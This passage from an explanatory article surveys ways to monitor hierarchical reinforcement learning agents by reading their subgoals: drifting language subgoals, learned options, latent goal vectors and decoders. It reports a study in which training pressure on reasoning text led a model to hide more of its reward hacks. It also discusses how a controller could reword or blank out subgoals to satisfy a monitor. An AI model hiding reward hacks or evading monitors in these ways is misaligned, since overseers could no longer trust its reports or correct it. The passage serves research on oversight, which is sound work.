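Sullivan and Koller think drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. Qwen could already produce a correct answer about 61% of the time, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma solved less than a tenth of the problems at first and roughly tripled or quadrupled that. The explanation is plausible, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for it, and Qwen may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the novelty of the task. If it is correct, controllers would be most likely to drift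 on tasks where they must invent a strategy.

The part of the study most relevant to reading subgoals is its examples of words changing what they refer to. In one problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama model labeled the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracted the discount, and got the correct grooming cost of $70. In another, Lily has made 50 friends and Amy 20 more than Lily. The Gemma model gave "Lily's total friends" as 100, then added 20 to get the correct combined total of 120.

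In both cases the label is wrong but the calculation still works. A monitor that took the labels literally would flag the model as having misunderstood the problem, so drift can cause false alarms as well as missed detections. Sullivan and Koller present these cases as anecdotes and did not count how often they occurred. Models this weak also mislabel things by accident, and two examples are not enough to tell a mistake from a new usage. Replacing the models' odd text with a trace of similar length from another problem made their original answers much less likely, so the models did depend on that text.

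Monitoring an agent with a similar model might not help. Other RLVR-trained copies of the same model (Llama or Gemma), which differed only in their random seed, had more trouble reading each other's reasoning than the supervised copies did. RLVR seems to have changed each copy's reasoning in a different way.

### Penalising the text

An obvious response is to have a monitor score the text during training and penalise whatever looks bad. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses an existing small training run to estimate what training pressure on written reasoning can do. Google looked at reward hacks, which earn reward without properly doing the task.

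Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so direct pressure on the reasoning was the likely cause. The run was not part of any production model.

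This finding is about reasoning text, and a model can act on something that its reasoning text leaves out. A controller can leave out less when the subgoal is the low-level policy's only instruction, because a subgoal that it never issues has no effect. It could still change the wording. If a monitor penalised "walk to the end wall", the coin controller might issue "move right" several times and get the same behaviour. If the low-level policy were also learning, "climb to the ledge" could come to mean walking to the wall. The controller might also learn the intended goal, as the penalty is meant to make it do, but a better score from the monitor would not show which of these had happened. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a two-level agent.

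Designs that give the low-level policy both the overall task and the subgoal are closer to Google's case. In such designs, the controller could issue an acceptable-looking but uninformative subgoal and leave the low-level policy to act on the task description.

### Keeping the words anchored

Language subgoals are probably most likely to keep their meaning when the low-level policy learns from human instructions and is then frozen, as in the work of Ahuja and colleagues. The controller then has to use words that policy has already learned. In the closest direct test, Lazaridou and colleagues retrained some of their speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. Success with people rose from 69% to 75% for a speaker trained directly on the reward, and from 81% to 86% for one that only chose among ready-made captions. Two other speakers changed little.

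Freezing the listener did not fully remove the problem. The first of those speakers succeeded 81% of the time with the frozen listener and 75% with people, and another succeeded 80% of the time with the listener and 68% with people. The speakers had apparently learned some of the listener's quirks. A controller could likewise find a strange phrase that happens to trigger a useful movement. Freezing also requires a large set of human instructions and prevents the low-level policy from learning new skills on the task, so the controller has to work around that policy's mistakes.

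Grounding losses let both levels keep learning, but they need images or other records that show what the words should refer to, and a separate model to check the match. They protect only the distinctions those records show. A picture can show that a jacket is black, but if the coin always lies beside the end wall, a picture of the agent arriving there fits "touch the coin" and "walk to the end wall" equally well. Pragmatic drift can also survive grounding, since "Mike has a hat" was true of the image.

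Leaving the text out of the reward avoids teaching the controller to satisfy the monitor. Google follows this policy for reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Under this policy, developers cannot use the monitor's judgement to train bad subgoals away. The policy also does nothing to stop ordinary drift, because a reward that ignores the text is what allowed "punk" to replace "child".

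These protections can work together, because anchoring a word's meaning doesn't require rewarding subgoals that look innocent. A developer could use human examples or grounding to keep the meanings of words stable, while keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. Rules about the form of the text may still reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1 model, where a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

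Developers can still use the monitor's findings to improve training by repairing flaws in the training environments, as Google does with signals from its monitors. If the monitor flagged the coin agent's subgoal "walk to the end wall", the developers could add levels with the coin on a ledge. The reward for reaching the coin would then correct the goal directly, and the controller would gain nothing from rewording its subgoals.

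## Option identities as subgoals

Many controllers pick a skill from a list and pass only its number to the lower level as the subgoal. A record of the subgoals might then be "3, 3, 1, 3", which is no use to a monitor who does not know what skill 3 does.

### The options framework

The standard term for such a skill is an option. An option $o$ has three parts:

- an initiation set $\mathcal{I}_o$, the states in which the agent may start the option
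- a policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, which picks actions while the option runs
- a termination rule $\beta_o(s)$, the probability that the option ends in state $s$

The controller is a policy over options, $\pi_\Omega(o \mid s)$. In the usual "call-and-return" arrangement, it picks an option, that option's policy acts until the termination rule ends it, and the controller picks again. The subgoal interface carries only the option's identity, which in the classical framework is just a position in a finite list.

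Some agents have options that are already named. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner with one option per room. Each option can start at the door of its room, follows a policy that cleans the room, and ends at the door to the next room. A monitor could easily follow a sequence of options such as "kitchen, hall, bedroom".

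A name is reliable only if training tied the skill to it. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a grasping option earns its own reward when the robot holds the object, so "grasp" describes what the skill learned to do. Designers still do much of this work by hand. Lintunen and Machado (2026) point out in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that designers have usually built in the structure that lets large reinforcement learning systems act at several time scales.

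Other agents learn their options from experience, and the designer may choose only how many there are. A label such as "Skill 3" then has no meaning before training, and someone has to find out afterwards what the option does.

### What option-critic learns

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents the best-known method of this kind. Option-critic learns the options' policies and termination rules from the return, the total reward for the task with later rewards counting for less. The controller learns at the same time. No option has a subgoal or a reward of its own, and every option can start in any state.

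Termination depends on how the current option compares with the others. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the return that the agent expects if it runs option $o$ from state $s$. With a controller that always picks the highest-valued option, the option advantage is

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o')$$

which is zero for the best option and negative for every other. Training adjusts the termination rule in proportion to $-A(s,o)$. If the best option in a state is worth 10 and the current one is worth 8, the advantage is −2, and the current option becomes more likely to end there in future.

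Unlike in Hierarchical Abstraction with Language, the task reward trains both levels, so a wrong goal need not sit in the controller. An option-critic version of the coin agent could learn a single option whose policy runs to the end wall from anywhere. The controller would issue "3" throughout, and the wrong goal would be inside skill 3. (FeUdal Networks, another two-level design, avoid part of this problem by having the controller send the lower level a goal to achieve.)

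Learned options are sometimes easy to describe. When Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options on the Atari game Seaquest, one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. In a maze of four rooms, options tended to end near the doorways. But these descriptions cover only movement, not purpose, much like the command "move left" in the robot systems.

### Two ways the options collapse

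Option-critic tends to lose its hierarchy during training, in one of two ways.

Options may become shorter until the agent switches options at every step. Single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind, so the agent gains no return by keeping an option going. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, add that random error in the value estimates can make another option look better and trigger a switch. Bacon and colleagues countered the shortening by adding 0.01 to the advantage, so that an option almost as good as the best one would continue. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a similar method, the deliberation cost, which sets how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one.

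Alternatively, an agent may use one option most of the time. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) describes an agent in a four-room environment that used one of its four options 88% of the time, another 12% of the time, and the other two never.

Either collapse gives a monitor little information. An agent that always uses the same option produces a record like "1, 1, 1, 1" whatever goal it is pursuing. An agent that switches options at every step produces as many subgoals as actions, and each subgoal reveals about as much as a single action.

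### The FourRooms study

More options usually make an option-critic agent reach its goal faster, which looks like evidence that the options have become useful skills. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested this on FourRooms, the maze from the original work, which has 104 open cells and a goal in the east doorway. The maze is small enough to calculate the best actions in every cell, so they could check each option cell by cell.

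They trained agents with one, two, four or eight options, using 350 random seeds for each setting. Then they froze each agent and switched off random exploration inside the options, but let the controller keep making 10% of its choices at random. They calculated exactly how many steps the agent would need on average, up to a limit of 1,000, so the results reflect what the agents had learned and don't depend on luck in test runs. Most of the figures below come from a version in which each step loses the agent one point, so the best policy takes the shortest path.

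#### Forced termination

Liu and Jing first forced every option to end after one step, so no option could be a lasting course of action. Extra options still helped. Going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps from 963 to 123 with forced termination, and from 962 to 117 with learned termination.

They also explained, with a proof, why learned termination could add so little. If the controller and the termination rule use the same values, the current option can never be worth more than the best available one, so a rule that continues only when the current option is worth more will end it every time. If the controller also explores, the rule can block that exploration. With the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, learned termination cut the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options and raised it by 11% to 37% with eight. Those last figures come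 from training episodes, and a neural-network version was not consistently better or worse with learned termination.

#### Unusable options

The researchers counted an option as unusable in a cell if its preferred action there did not bring the agent closer to the goal. A typical option was unusable in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight.

The cause was a learning rule that, in the original settings, could raise an action's probability from 25% to over 99.9% after one slightly favourable result. The option then almost never tried anything else in that cell, so it could not correct a bad choice. Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis".

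Extra options helped because the options failed in different cells. The next table comes from a version of the maze where half of all moves sent the agent to a random cell. It sorts the cells across all 350 seeds by what went wrong.

| Options | Every option is unusable | A usable option exists, but the controller prefers an unusable one | The controller prefers a usable option | Expected steps |
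|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 220.5 |

If the eight options had failed independently, all of them would have failed together in about 1.5% of cells. The measured rate was 3.9%, which is about what six independent options would give. The pattern was much the same with the original reward, where joint failure fell from 47.5% to 3.3%.

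Directly repairing the options removed the need for so many. The researchers took half-trained agents and made their options try a random action 10% of the time for the rest of training. With one option and the original reward, this cut the expected number of steps from 307 to 55 and helped for all 350 seeds. With eight options, the same change made performance slightly worse.

#### What this means for a monitor

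An option's number does not mean the same thing everywhere. The same option can move the agent toward the goal in one cell and push it against a wall in the next, so a label based on a few observations may be wrong in other cells.

Several option numbers can also be interchangeable. With eight options that are each usable in about 41% of cells, an average cell has about three usable options. A monitor may therefore learn nothing about the agent's goal from a switch from option 2 to option 5. Since the agents did just as well when the controller chose again at every step, good performance is not evidence that an option number represents a skill.

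The evidence comes from a tiny maze and an unusually abrupt learning rule, so the 59% figure probably does not apply to other agents. A neural-network agent with one option also failed in a gentler setting, but the researchers could not sort its states the same way.

### Separating controller errors from skill errors

The sorting in the table can help diagnose other two-level agents. Suppose the coin is on a ledge and the agent is standing underneath. If none of its skills lets it climb, the fault is in the skills. The controller is at fault if one of them does but it picks another that walks the agent on to the wall.

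Testing this requires knowing which actions are acceptable in each state. Liu and Jing could calculate these for their maze, but nobody can do so for a household robot. They suggest using a trusted reference policy or a learned estimate of value instead, though the diagnosis is then only as reliable as the substitute.

A controller can also make errors without having the wrong goal. The controllers in this study trained on the correct reward and faced no change of circumstances, yet with eight options they preferred an unusable one in 43% of cells. A monitor that treated every such choice as a sign of goal misgeneralization would raise many false alarms.

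It might help to sort the same states twice, first using the actions that lead to the coin and then using those that lead to the end wall, though nobody seems to have tried this. A merely incompetent controller should make many errors by both standards, while one that has learned the wrong goal should make many by the coin standard and few by the wall standard.

### Running an option from many states

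The most direct way to label an option is to watch it run. Lintunen and Machado did this with Wayfarer, an agent that discovers options while it learns Atari games. Wayfarer learns features that change slowly as the agent moves and trains two options for each feature, one to increase it and one to decrease it. The researchers switched off termination and started options from several places.

In the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, option 9 went right and down ladders, while option 8 went left and used any ropes on the way. Both options came from a point in training when the agent had seen only the first room, and both behaved the same way in rooms that were new to it. These hand-picked examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, show that a learned option number can keep the same meaning in different rooms.

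An option's meaning may change during training. In the detective game *Private Eye*, one option began by moving at random and learned, within the first 6% of training, to travel all the way to a gun that the player needs. Chunduru and Precup found that option-critic's options kept changing even after the agent's performance had settled. A monitor should therefore label the options of the finished agent and relabel them after any further training.

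Wayfarer's controller can also choose single actions. It seems to favour options in newly discovered rooms and single actions in familiar ones, so the record of option numbers may contain fewer entries where the agent is most practised.

For the coin agent, the test states must include levels with the coin on a ledge. Otherwise a monitor might see skill 3 reach the end wall and label it "get the coin". A skill's initiation set, the states where it can start, could give a further clue if the agent learned one. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) trains classifiers to predict where each skill can start and end, and the controller may choose only skills that can start in the current state. It is easy to tell what a skill does if it starts under ledges and ends on top of them.

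### Predictable endings

An option is easier to label if it always ends in the same place. The Termination Critic of Harutyunyan and colleagues trains the termination rule for this and ignores the task reward while doing so. It minimises the entropy

$$H(X_f \mid o)$$

where $X_f$ is the state in which option $o$ ends. Entropy measures how spread out the end states are, and it is zero if the option always ends in one state, wherever it starts. The options' policies still learn from the task reward.

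In a four-room maze whose goal kept moving, the resulting options mostly ended in small, distinct regions, though some had more than one such region. Under option-critic with a deliberation cost, options tended to either never end or end in every state, so a monitor has no particular end point to look for.

Any single end state satisfies this objective equally well, and in a small test the method favoured the state that the option visited most. For the coin agent that would probably be the end of the level. A monitor could label the skill "go to the end", but in the training levels the coin is also there.

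Like target states, the options that many other methods discover do not show which details matter. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) criticises these methods for creating skills that aim at an entire state, so that a skill for grabbing a cup from a cluttered table becomes tied to the position of every object on the table.

### Diversity and attention

Other methods train options to differ, so that each number stands for something different. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) adds a bonus to the task reward when options would choose different actions in the same state. It also trains options to end where this difference is unusually large, so that the controller chooses again where its choice matters.

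One of their tests resembles the coin agent's situation. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, the options in a sample run ended in the stem, before the agent had committed to either side. A single option then took it to one of the goals. If the coin agent had options like these, the controller would choose a new option under the ledge, and a monitor could watch for that moment.

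In the T-maze, both goals gave a reward during training, but the coin agent never had a reason to climb to a ledge. Its options might therefore differ only in how they reach the wall, perhaps by running or jumping. The bonus compares actions, so it would count these options as diverse.

Chunduru and Precup give each option an attention mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the agent's observation. The option's policy, value and termination rule all depend on the masked observation. Training encourages the masks to differ. In the four-room maze, each option specialised in its own area, and the four options ran 20%, 34%, 8% and 38% of the time. The mask is a rough label for where an option applies, although an option still ran with probability 0.17 in places where its own mask was close to zero.

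Masks could give unusually direct evidence about the coin agent. If every option's mask set the coin's part of the image to zero, the coin could not affect either the choice of option or the actions. This is stronger evidence than a picture of what a network seems to respond to, because multiplying by zero removes the information. But real masks are seldom exactly zero. In most of the Atari experiments, they also applied to the network's internal features, so the researchers had to judge from the game screen that one option "appears to focus on" fish and divers. A mask that lets the coin through also would not show that the agent's goal is to get the coin.

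### Usage statistics

A monitor can also record when and where the controller uses each option. This takes little compute and quickly reveals when one option has come to dominate. Kamat and Precup plotted how many steps each of two options was active during training and found that one soon dominated under option-critic, while their own method kept both in use.

The counts apply only to the trained agent they came from. Chunduru and Precup found that each of option-critic's four options ran about a quarter of the time when averaged over ten training runs, but that one option dominated within each run, and the dominant option varied from run to run. Skill 3 in one training run of the coin agent may therefore have nothing in common with skill 3 in another.

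Counts from ordinary training levels would not reveal the coin agent's goal, because the coin is always at the wall in those levels. A better test would compare pairs of levels that are identical except for the coin's position. If the controller chooses the same options in the same places whether the coin is on the ledge or at the wall, its choices do not depend on the coin's position. The monitor can conclude this without knowing what any of the numbers mean.

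A change in the option numbers would be harder to interpret, since the controller might have swapped one interchangeable option for another. Unchanged numbers are also inconclusive if the options' own inputs include the coin, because skill 3 might climb to the ledge when the coin is there and walk to the wall when it is not. The monitor would have to compare the agent's movements as well as its choices of option.

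## Latent goal vectors and how to decode them

Some controllers pass down a subgoal as a list of numbers, usually called a latent goal vector, in a representation that the network learned for itself. A log of the coin agent's subgoals might begin "0.12, −0.40, 0.07" and continue for hundreds of entries. Nobody chose what each number measures, so a monitor needs a decoder, a program that turns the vector into a picture or a sentence. A decoder can help only if training tied the vector to something in the agent's world, and some designs tie it much more firmly than others.

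### FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent whose two levels share the first part of their network. This shared encoder turns the screen image into a list of features, $z_t$. At each time step $t$, the agent then does the following:

1. The controller turns the features into its own state vector, $s_t$.
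2. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, reads $s_t$ and outputs a vector. The agent rescales this to length 1 to get the goal, $g_t$.
3. The agent adds up the goals from the last $c$ steps (10 in the experiments) and compresses the sum into 16 numbers, $w_t$.
4. The low-level policy reads the features and produces a matrix $U_t$, which has a row of 16 numbers for each possible action.
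5. Multiplying each row by $w_t$ gives a score for each action, and the agent turns the scores into probabilities.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$w_t=\phi\Big(\sum_{i=t-c}^{t} g_i\Big),\qquad \pi_t=\mathrm{softmax}(U_t w_t)$$

where $\phi$ is the compression and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

The agent sums its recent goals before passing them to the low-level policy, so the policy's instructions change smoothly. The latest goal, $g_t$, makes up only about a tenth of that sum, so a monitor should decode the sum as well as $g_t$.

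The compression $\phi$ has no bias (constant) term. A bias would let the low-level policy learn to cancel the goals, so that it received the same 16 numbers whatever the controller did. Because $\phi$ has no bias, the only constant output it can produce is zero, which would make every action equally likely. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the goal always influences the agent's behaviour. This is weaker than subgoal faithfulness, since a policy can react to a goal without moving in the goal's direction.

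### Why the goal is a direction

The controller learns from this update:

$$\nabla g_t = A_t\,\nabla_\theta \cos\big(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights, and $A_t$ is the advantage, the amount by which the agent's return exceeded the controller's estimate. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for right angles, to −1 for opposite directions. When $A_t$ is positive, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved over the next $c$ steps, and when $A_t$ is negative, it turns the goal away from that direction. The update treats the states as fixed because otherwise training could improve the match by changing how the network represents them.

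The low-level policy earns an extra reward for moving the state in the direction of recent goals:

$$r^I_t=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\big(s_t-s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

Both formulas compare the goal with a change in the controller's state, so $g_t$ comes to mean "move the state this way".

A more conventional method would train the whole network end to end, with the signals that adjust the weights flowing from the low-level policy's actions back into the controller's output. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the goals would then lose any semantic meaning and become "just internal latent variables". Nothing would link the numbers in $g_t$ to states, so the controller could use any private code that led to well-rewarded actions. The translation models that wrote "punk" for "child" were similarly unconstrained. A version of the agent trained this way scored significantly worse, though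 the score does not measure how much meaning its goals had.

A small example shows how the update works. Suppose the state has only two numbers and moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5) over ten steps. The change is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the goal was (1, 0), the cosine is

$$\frac{3\times 1+4\times 0}{5\times 1}=0.6$$

Now suppose the advantage was 2 and the update adjusts the goal's angle directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. The cosine rises at a rate of 0.8 per radian as the goal turns towards the change, so the update turns the goal by 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.16 radians, or about 9 degrees. The new goal is roughly (0.99, 0.16), and its cosine with the change is 0.72. With an advantage of −2, the goal would turn 9 degrees the other way and the cosine would drop to 0.46.

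The cosine ignores distance, so under the original goal of (1, 0), the low-level policy would earn the full reward for moving from (2, 1) to either (7, 1) or (2.5, 1). The same goal also points towards different places from different starting states, so a monitor needs to know the current state to interpret it. Even then, the monitor learns only which direction the agent should head. For the coin agent, a goal that meant "further right" would be as ambiguous as the command "move right".

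The agent uses directions as goals because the low-level policy can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and because it can reuse one direction in many situations. A version of the agent with fixed target points did worse.

### Matching goals to later frames

Vezhnevets and colleagues examined the goals from the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player's first reward is for picking up a key. For each time step, they searched the later frames for the one whose state lay closest to the direction of the goal. A few frames were the best match far more often than the rest, and these showed useful waypoints. Two of them were roughly the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had picked by hand as subgoals for the same game.

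This is some evidence that the goals were consistent and related to the task. But the search always returns a frame, however poor the match, and it covers only places the agent later visited. If the controller was aiming somewhere the agent never reached, the search would return some other place. Some frames may also be distinctive enough to match many different directions, and running the search with random vectors would show how much this matters. The method can't detect a wrong goal in time to stop the agent, because it needs frames from after the goal was set.

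### Holding one goal fixed

For the submarine game *Seaquest*, the researchers recorded goals during play, fed one of them to the low-level policy for a whole episode, and averaged the submarine's positions into a map. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air. In a water maze, where the agent searches a pool for a hidden platform, they held each of several randomly chosen goals fixed for 200 steps, and the goals produced different paths.

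The researchers changed the goal and saw the behaviour change, which is stronger evidence than matching frames. The same test can be run before an agent is deployed. A monitor could build a catalogue of goals and their effects, as with options, though there is no finite list of vectors to test.

The published maps and paths cover only a few goals. They show that some goals produce recognisable behaviour, but not how many do, or whether a goal has the same effect in an unfamiliar level. A constant goal is also an unusual input for the policy, which normally receives a changing blend of goals.

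The low-level policy in FeUdal Networks learns from the game's reward as well as from following goals, so it might surface for air under many different goals. As in option-critic, this policy could also develop a wrong goal, which the decoder could not detect. The agent did worse when Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the game's reward from the low-level policy's training, so developers have a reason to keep that reward.

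### Director

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that giving the low-level policy the task reward raises doubt about whether the high-level controller helps. In the standard version of the paper's agent, Director, the low-level policy earns reward only for reaching goals.

Director has a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. The world model summarises what the agent has seen as a state of 1,024 numbers, and its image decoder learns to reconstruct the camera image from that state. Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be hard for the controller, so two other networks learn to compress states into short codes and expand the codes back into states. Each code has eight positions with eight options each, so there are $8^8$ (about 16.8 million) possible codes.

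The controller picks a code every eight steps. The goal decoder expands the code into a full state, $g$, which the low-level policy tries to reach. To make the goal inspectable, the world model's image decoder can turn $g$ into an image like those the agent observes.

The low-level policy's reward is

$$r_t=\frac{g\cdot s_{t+1}}{m^2},\qquad m=\max(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert s_{t+1}\rVert)$$

where the double bars denote a vector's length. Take a goal of (3, 4) and a state of (6, 8). They point the same way, so their cosine is 1, but the state is twice as long and the reward is only 50/100 = 0.5. The policy earns the full reward only when the state matches the goal in both direction and length. Director's goals are therefore target states, which are easier to draw than the directions in FeUdal Networks.

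The controller can choose a goal far more than eight steps away, and often learns to pick the most distant one the low-level policy can reach. A decoded picture may therefore show a goal the agent will not reach before the controller chooses again.

Director's low-level policy normally receives no task reward, which lowered Director's scores on standard benchmarks. When Hafner and colleagues gave that policy some task reward too, Director matched DreamerV2, a leading flat agent at the time. The standard version is better for monitoring because only its high-level controller learns from the task reward.

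### What Director's goals looked like

Hafner and colleagues published decoded goals from several environments:

| Environment | What the decoded goals showed | What a reader still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a survival game | More wood, stone and tools in the inventory display; a cave or small island to hide in at night | How the agent will get the materials |
| DMLab, a 3D maze | The animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and jumps to a new place | The route |
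| Walker, a simulated pair of legs | A body leaning forward with both feet off the ground, above a shifting floor pattern | The speed |
| Pong | A higher score on the display | How the agent will win the points |

Hafner and colleagues note that the Walker images cannot show velocity, although the goal vectors can contain it. They think the controller was probably also setting a high forward speed. A monitor could not tell from the image alone whether the robot should hold the pose or run through it.

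The pictures can also contain details that don't affect the agent's behaviour, so a monitor who takes every detail seriously would overinterpret them. In another DMLab task, the low-level policy reached the balloons in the decoded goals regardless of the wall textures around them. It had apparently learned to ignore parts of a goal that it could not achieve.

A monitor could easily misjudge a single decoded goal. In one maze episode, a four-legged robot had to find and touch a reward object. The decoded goals showed a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the object, and finally a brown wall behind the object. The last goal served the task because it made the robot step onto the object, but someone who saw only that picture might suspect the controller of seeking walls.

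The decoded goals showed signs of success (the animation in DMLab and the score in Pong), so we cannot tell from them whether the controller would still pursue the task if those signs no longer matched actual success.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use decoded goals to investigate failures afterwards and, in some situations, to step in. They did not test either use. The published pictures are examples from agents that had learned their tasks, and the researchers do not report how often a decoded goal made sense.

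### Decoders added after training

Many newer world models have no image decoder because they learn to predict their own future states instead of future images. Researchers who want to see those states train a separate decoder afterwards, which the agent does not use to make decisions.

Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) did this in *LePlanner* for a planner that works with states of 192 numbers. The planner is not a two-level agent, but a controller could pass down the same kind of vector. They compared each decoder's error with the error from always guessing the average image, which is a sensible baseline because most of the picture in these tasks never changes and even a poor decoder can get the background right.

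In a task where an agent moves between two rooms, the decoder's error on new episodes was 324 times smaller than the baseline. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, it was 7.1 times smaller on held-out frames from the existing data, but only 3.7 times smaller on fresh frames. The held-out test was probably too easy because neighbouring frames look alike. Bansal and colleagues say that the block-pushing decoder is good enough to locate the block and the agent, but that its blur is not evidence about the world model.

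They also devised a useful check, which compares three pictures of the same moment:

- the real frame
- the real frame after the system has encoded it and decoded it again
- the decoded picture of the state that the planner predicted

Any difference between the real frames and the re-encoded frames comes from the encoding and decoding. Bansal and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between the re-encoded frames and the predicted ones to the world model's prediction. In one two-room episode, the re-encoded frames matched the real ones throughout, but the predicted frames showed the agent stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent went through the doorway. The decoder was working well, so the world model was probably wrong.

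This reasoning assumes the decoder is as accurate on predicted states as on real ones. A controller's subgoal may be unlike any state encoded from a real frame, in which case there is no real frame to re-encode.

Caselli and colleagues, who located a fault in the higher level of a block-pushing agent by swapping good subgoals for bad ones, tested a decoder on states from real future frames and on states that the high-level model had predicted. On a similarity score where 1 means identical images, the decoder scored 0.991 for the real frames and 0.983 for the predicted states. Both scores look excellent, but the average squared error per pixel was more than twice as high for the predicted states, at 0.0097 compared with 0.0040.

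The way they trained the decoder makes the second score harder to interpret:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert D(z)-o\rVert^2+0.5\,\lVert D(\hat z)-o\rVert^2$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $o$ is the real future image, $z$ is the state encoded from that image and $\hat z$ is the predicted state. The second term trains the decoder to produce the real future image even when the predicted state is slightly wrong. The decoder can therefore learn to correct the world model's mistakes, which would make a faulty prediction look accurate. Such a decoder may help to show what information a state contains, but a monitor needs to see the subgoal with its faults.

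### Whether blur means a bad subgoal

The predicted states in that test came from real sequences of actions. When the high-level planner searched freely for subgoals, the decoded pictures were diffuse, and the objects in them were hard to locate. Caselli and colleagues then kept the search close to action sequences from the training data. The pictures became sharper, and the agent reached states that matched them better. Its success rate on medium-length tasks also rose by ten percentage points, so blur in this case was a sign of poor subgoals.

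Blurriness in the decoded subgoals was less of a warning in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which used the same kind of interface on a real robot arm. The paper reports a 70% success rate at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere, compared with 0% for the single-level version. The high-level planner described each stretch of movement with a few numbers. Using fewer numbers made the decoded subgoals blurrier, but they often still showed the direction of motion or whether the gripper was touching something, which was enough for planning. With more numbers, the subgoals were often harder for the low-level planner to reach.

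A monitor therefore cannot use one threshold for blur across different agents. A sudden change in sharpness within one agent might be more informative, but it would suggest only that the subgoal is unusual or unreachable, and a controller with the wrong goal can choose subgoals that are neither. For example, the coin agent's end wall should decode very clearly, because the agent went there in every training level.

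### Putting latent plans into words

A decoder can also produce text. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which translates the sequence of states an agent imagines when planning inside a world model into a description of what the agent will do and what will happen as a result. As with LePlanner, the agent has a single policy, so this work tests reading plans rather than a controller's subgoals.

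The translator learned from a narrator, a program the researchers wrote for each environment. During training, the narrator used the simulator's records to describe what had happened, and the translator learned to produce the same description from the agent's internal states. After training, the translator works without those records.

To test it, Barker and Leonetti translated plans of 16 steps, had the agent carry them out, and compared each translation with the narrator's account of the result. The two agreed closely in Crafter and fairly well in a simulated kitchen. In a third environment, teleporters sent the agent to random places, so a single plan could have several outcomes. There they translated 30 imagined versions of each plan and found that how often each outcome was described roughly matched its actual probability. A monitor of an agent in an unpredictable setting would also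 need more than one translation of each plan.

When a translation does not match what happens, Barker and Leonetti cannot tell whether the world model predicted wrongly or the translator misread a correct prediction. This matters for finding wrong goals. If a household robot's translated plan is "put the glass on the table" and the robot drops the glass, the translator could have accurately reported a bad prediction. Even an accurate forecast does not reveal the agent's purpose. "The agent will reach the end wall" could be true even if the agent is looking for the coin.

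The translator can describe only what the narrator describes. Its output is therefore predictable, and developers can have it mention whatever matters for safety, provided they think of those things beforehand. If the coin game's narrator described only jumps and positions, the translations would never mention a coin, whatever the agent's states contained. Text also doesn't blur visibly as a poor image does, so an uncertain translation can look as definite as a reliable one.

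Barker and Leonetti compared two ways of training the translator. In one, the translator only read the world model's states. In the other, its errors also changed the world model, pushing it toward states that were easier to translate. Translation quality was similar either way. The second method did not make the agent worse at its tasks in these tests, and it seemed to improve performance in the kitchen.

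### Reading a subgoal from a network's activations

A monitor that only has to tell a few known subgoals apart may not need a picture or description of them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. The training data had no labels for which place an agent was heading for.

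The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to identify the current subgoal. In a grid world, the probe's confidence in the correct subgoal rose as the agent moved. The network had evidently learned to infer where the agent was going, although it was trained only to predict the next step.

They also tried to control the network through the same activations. For each subgoal, they trained a small matrix $U$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

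$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

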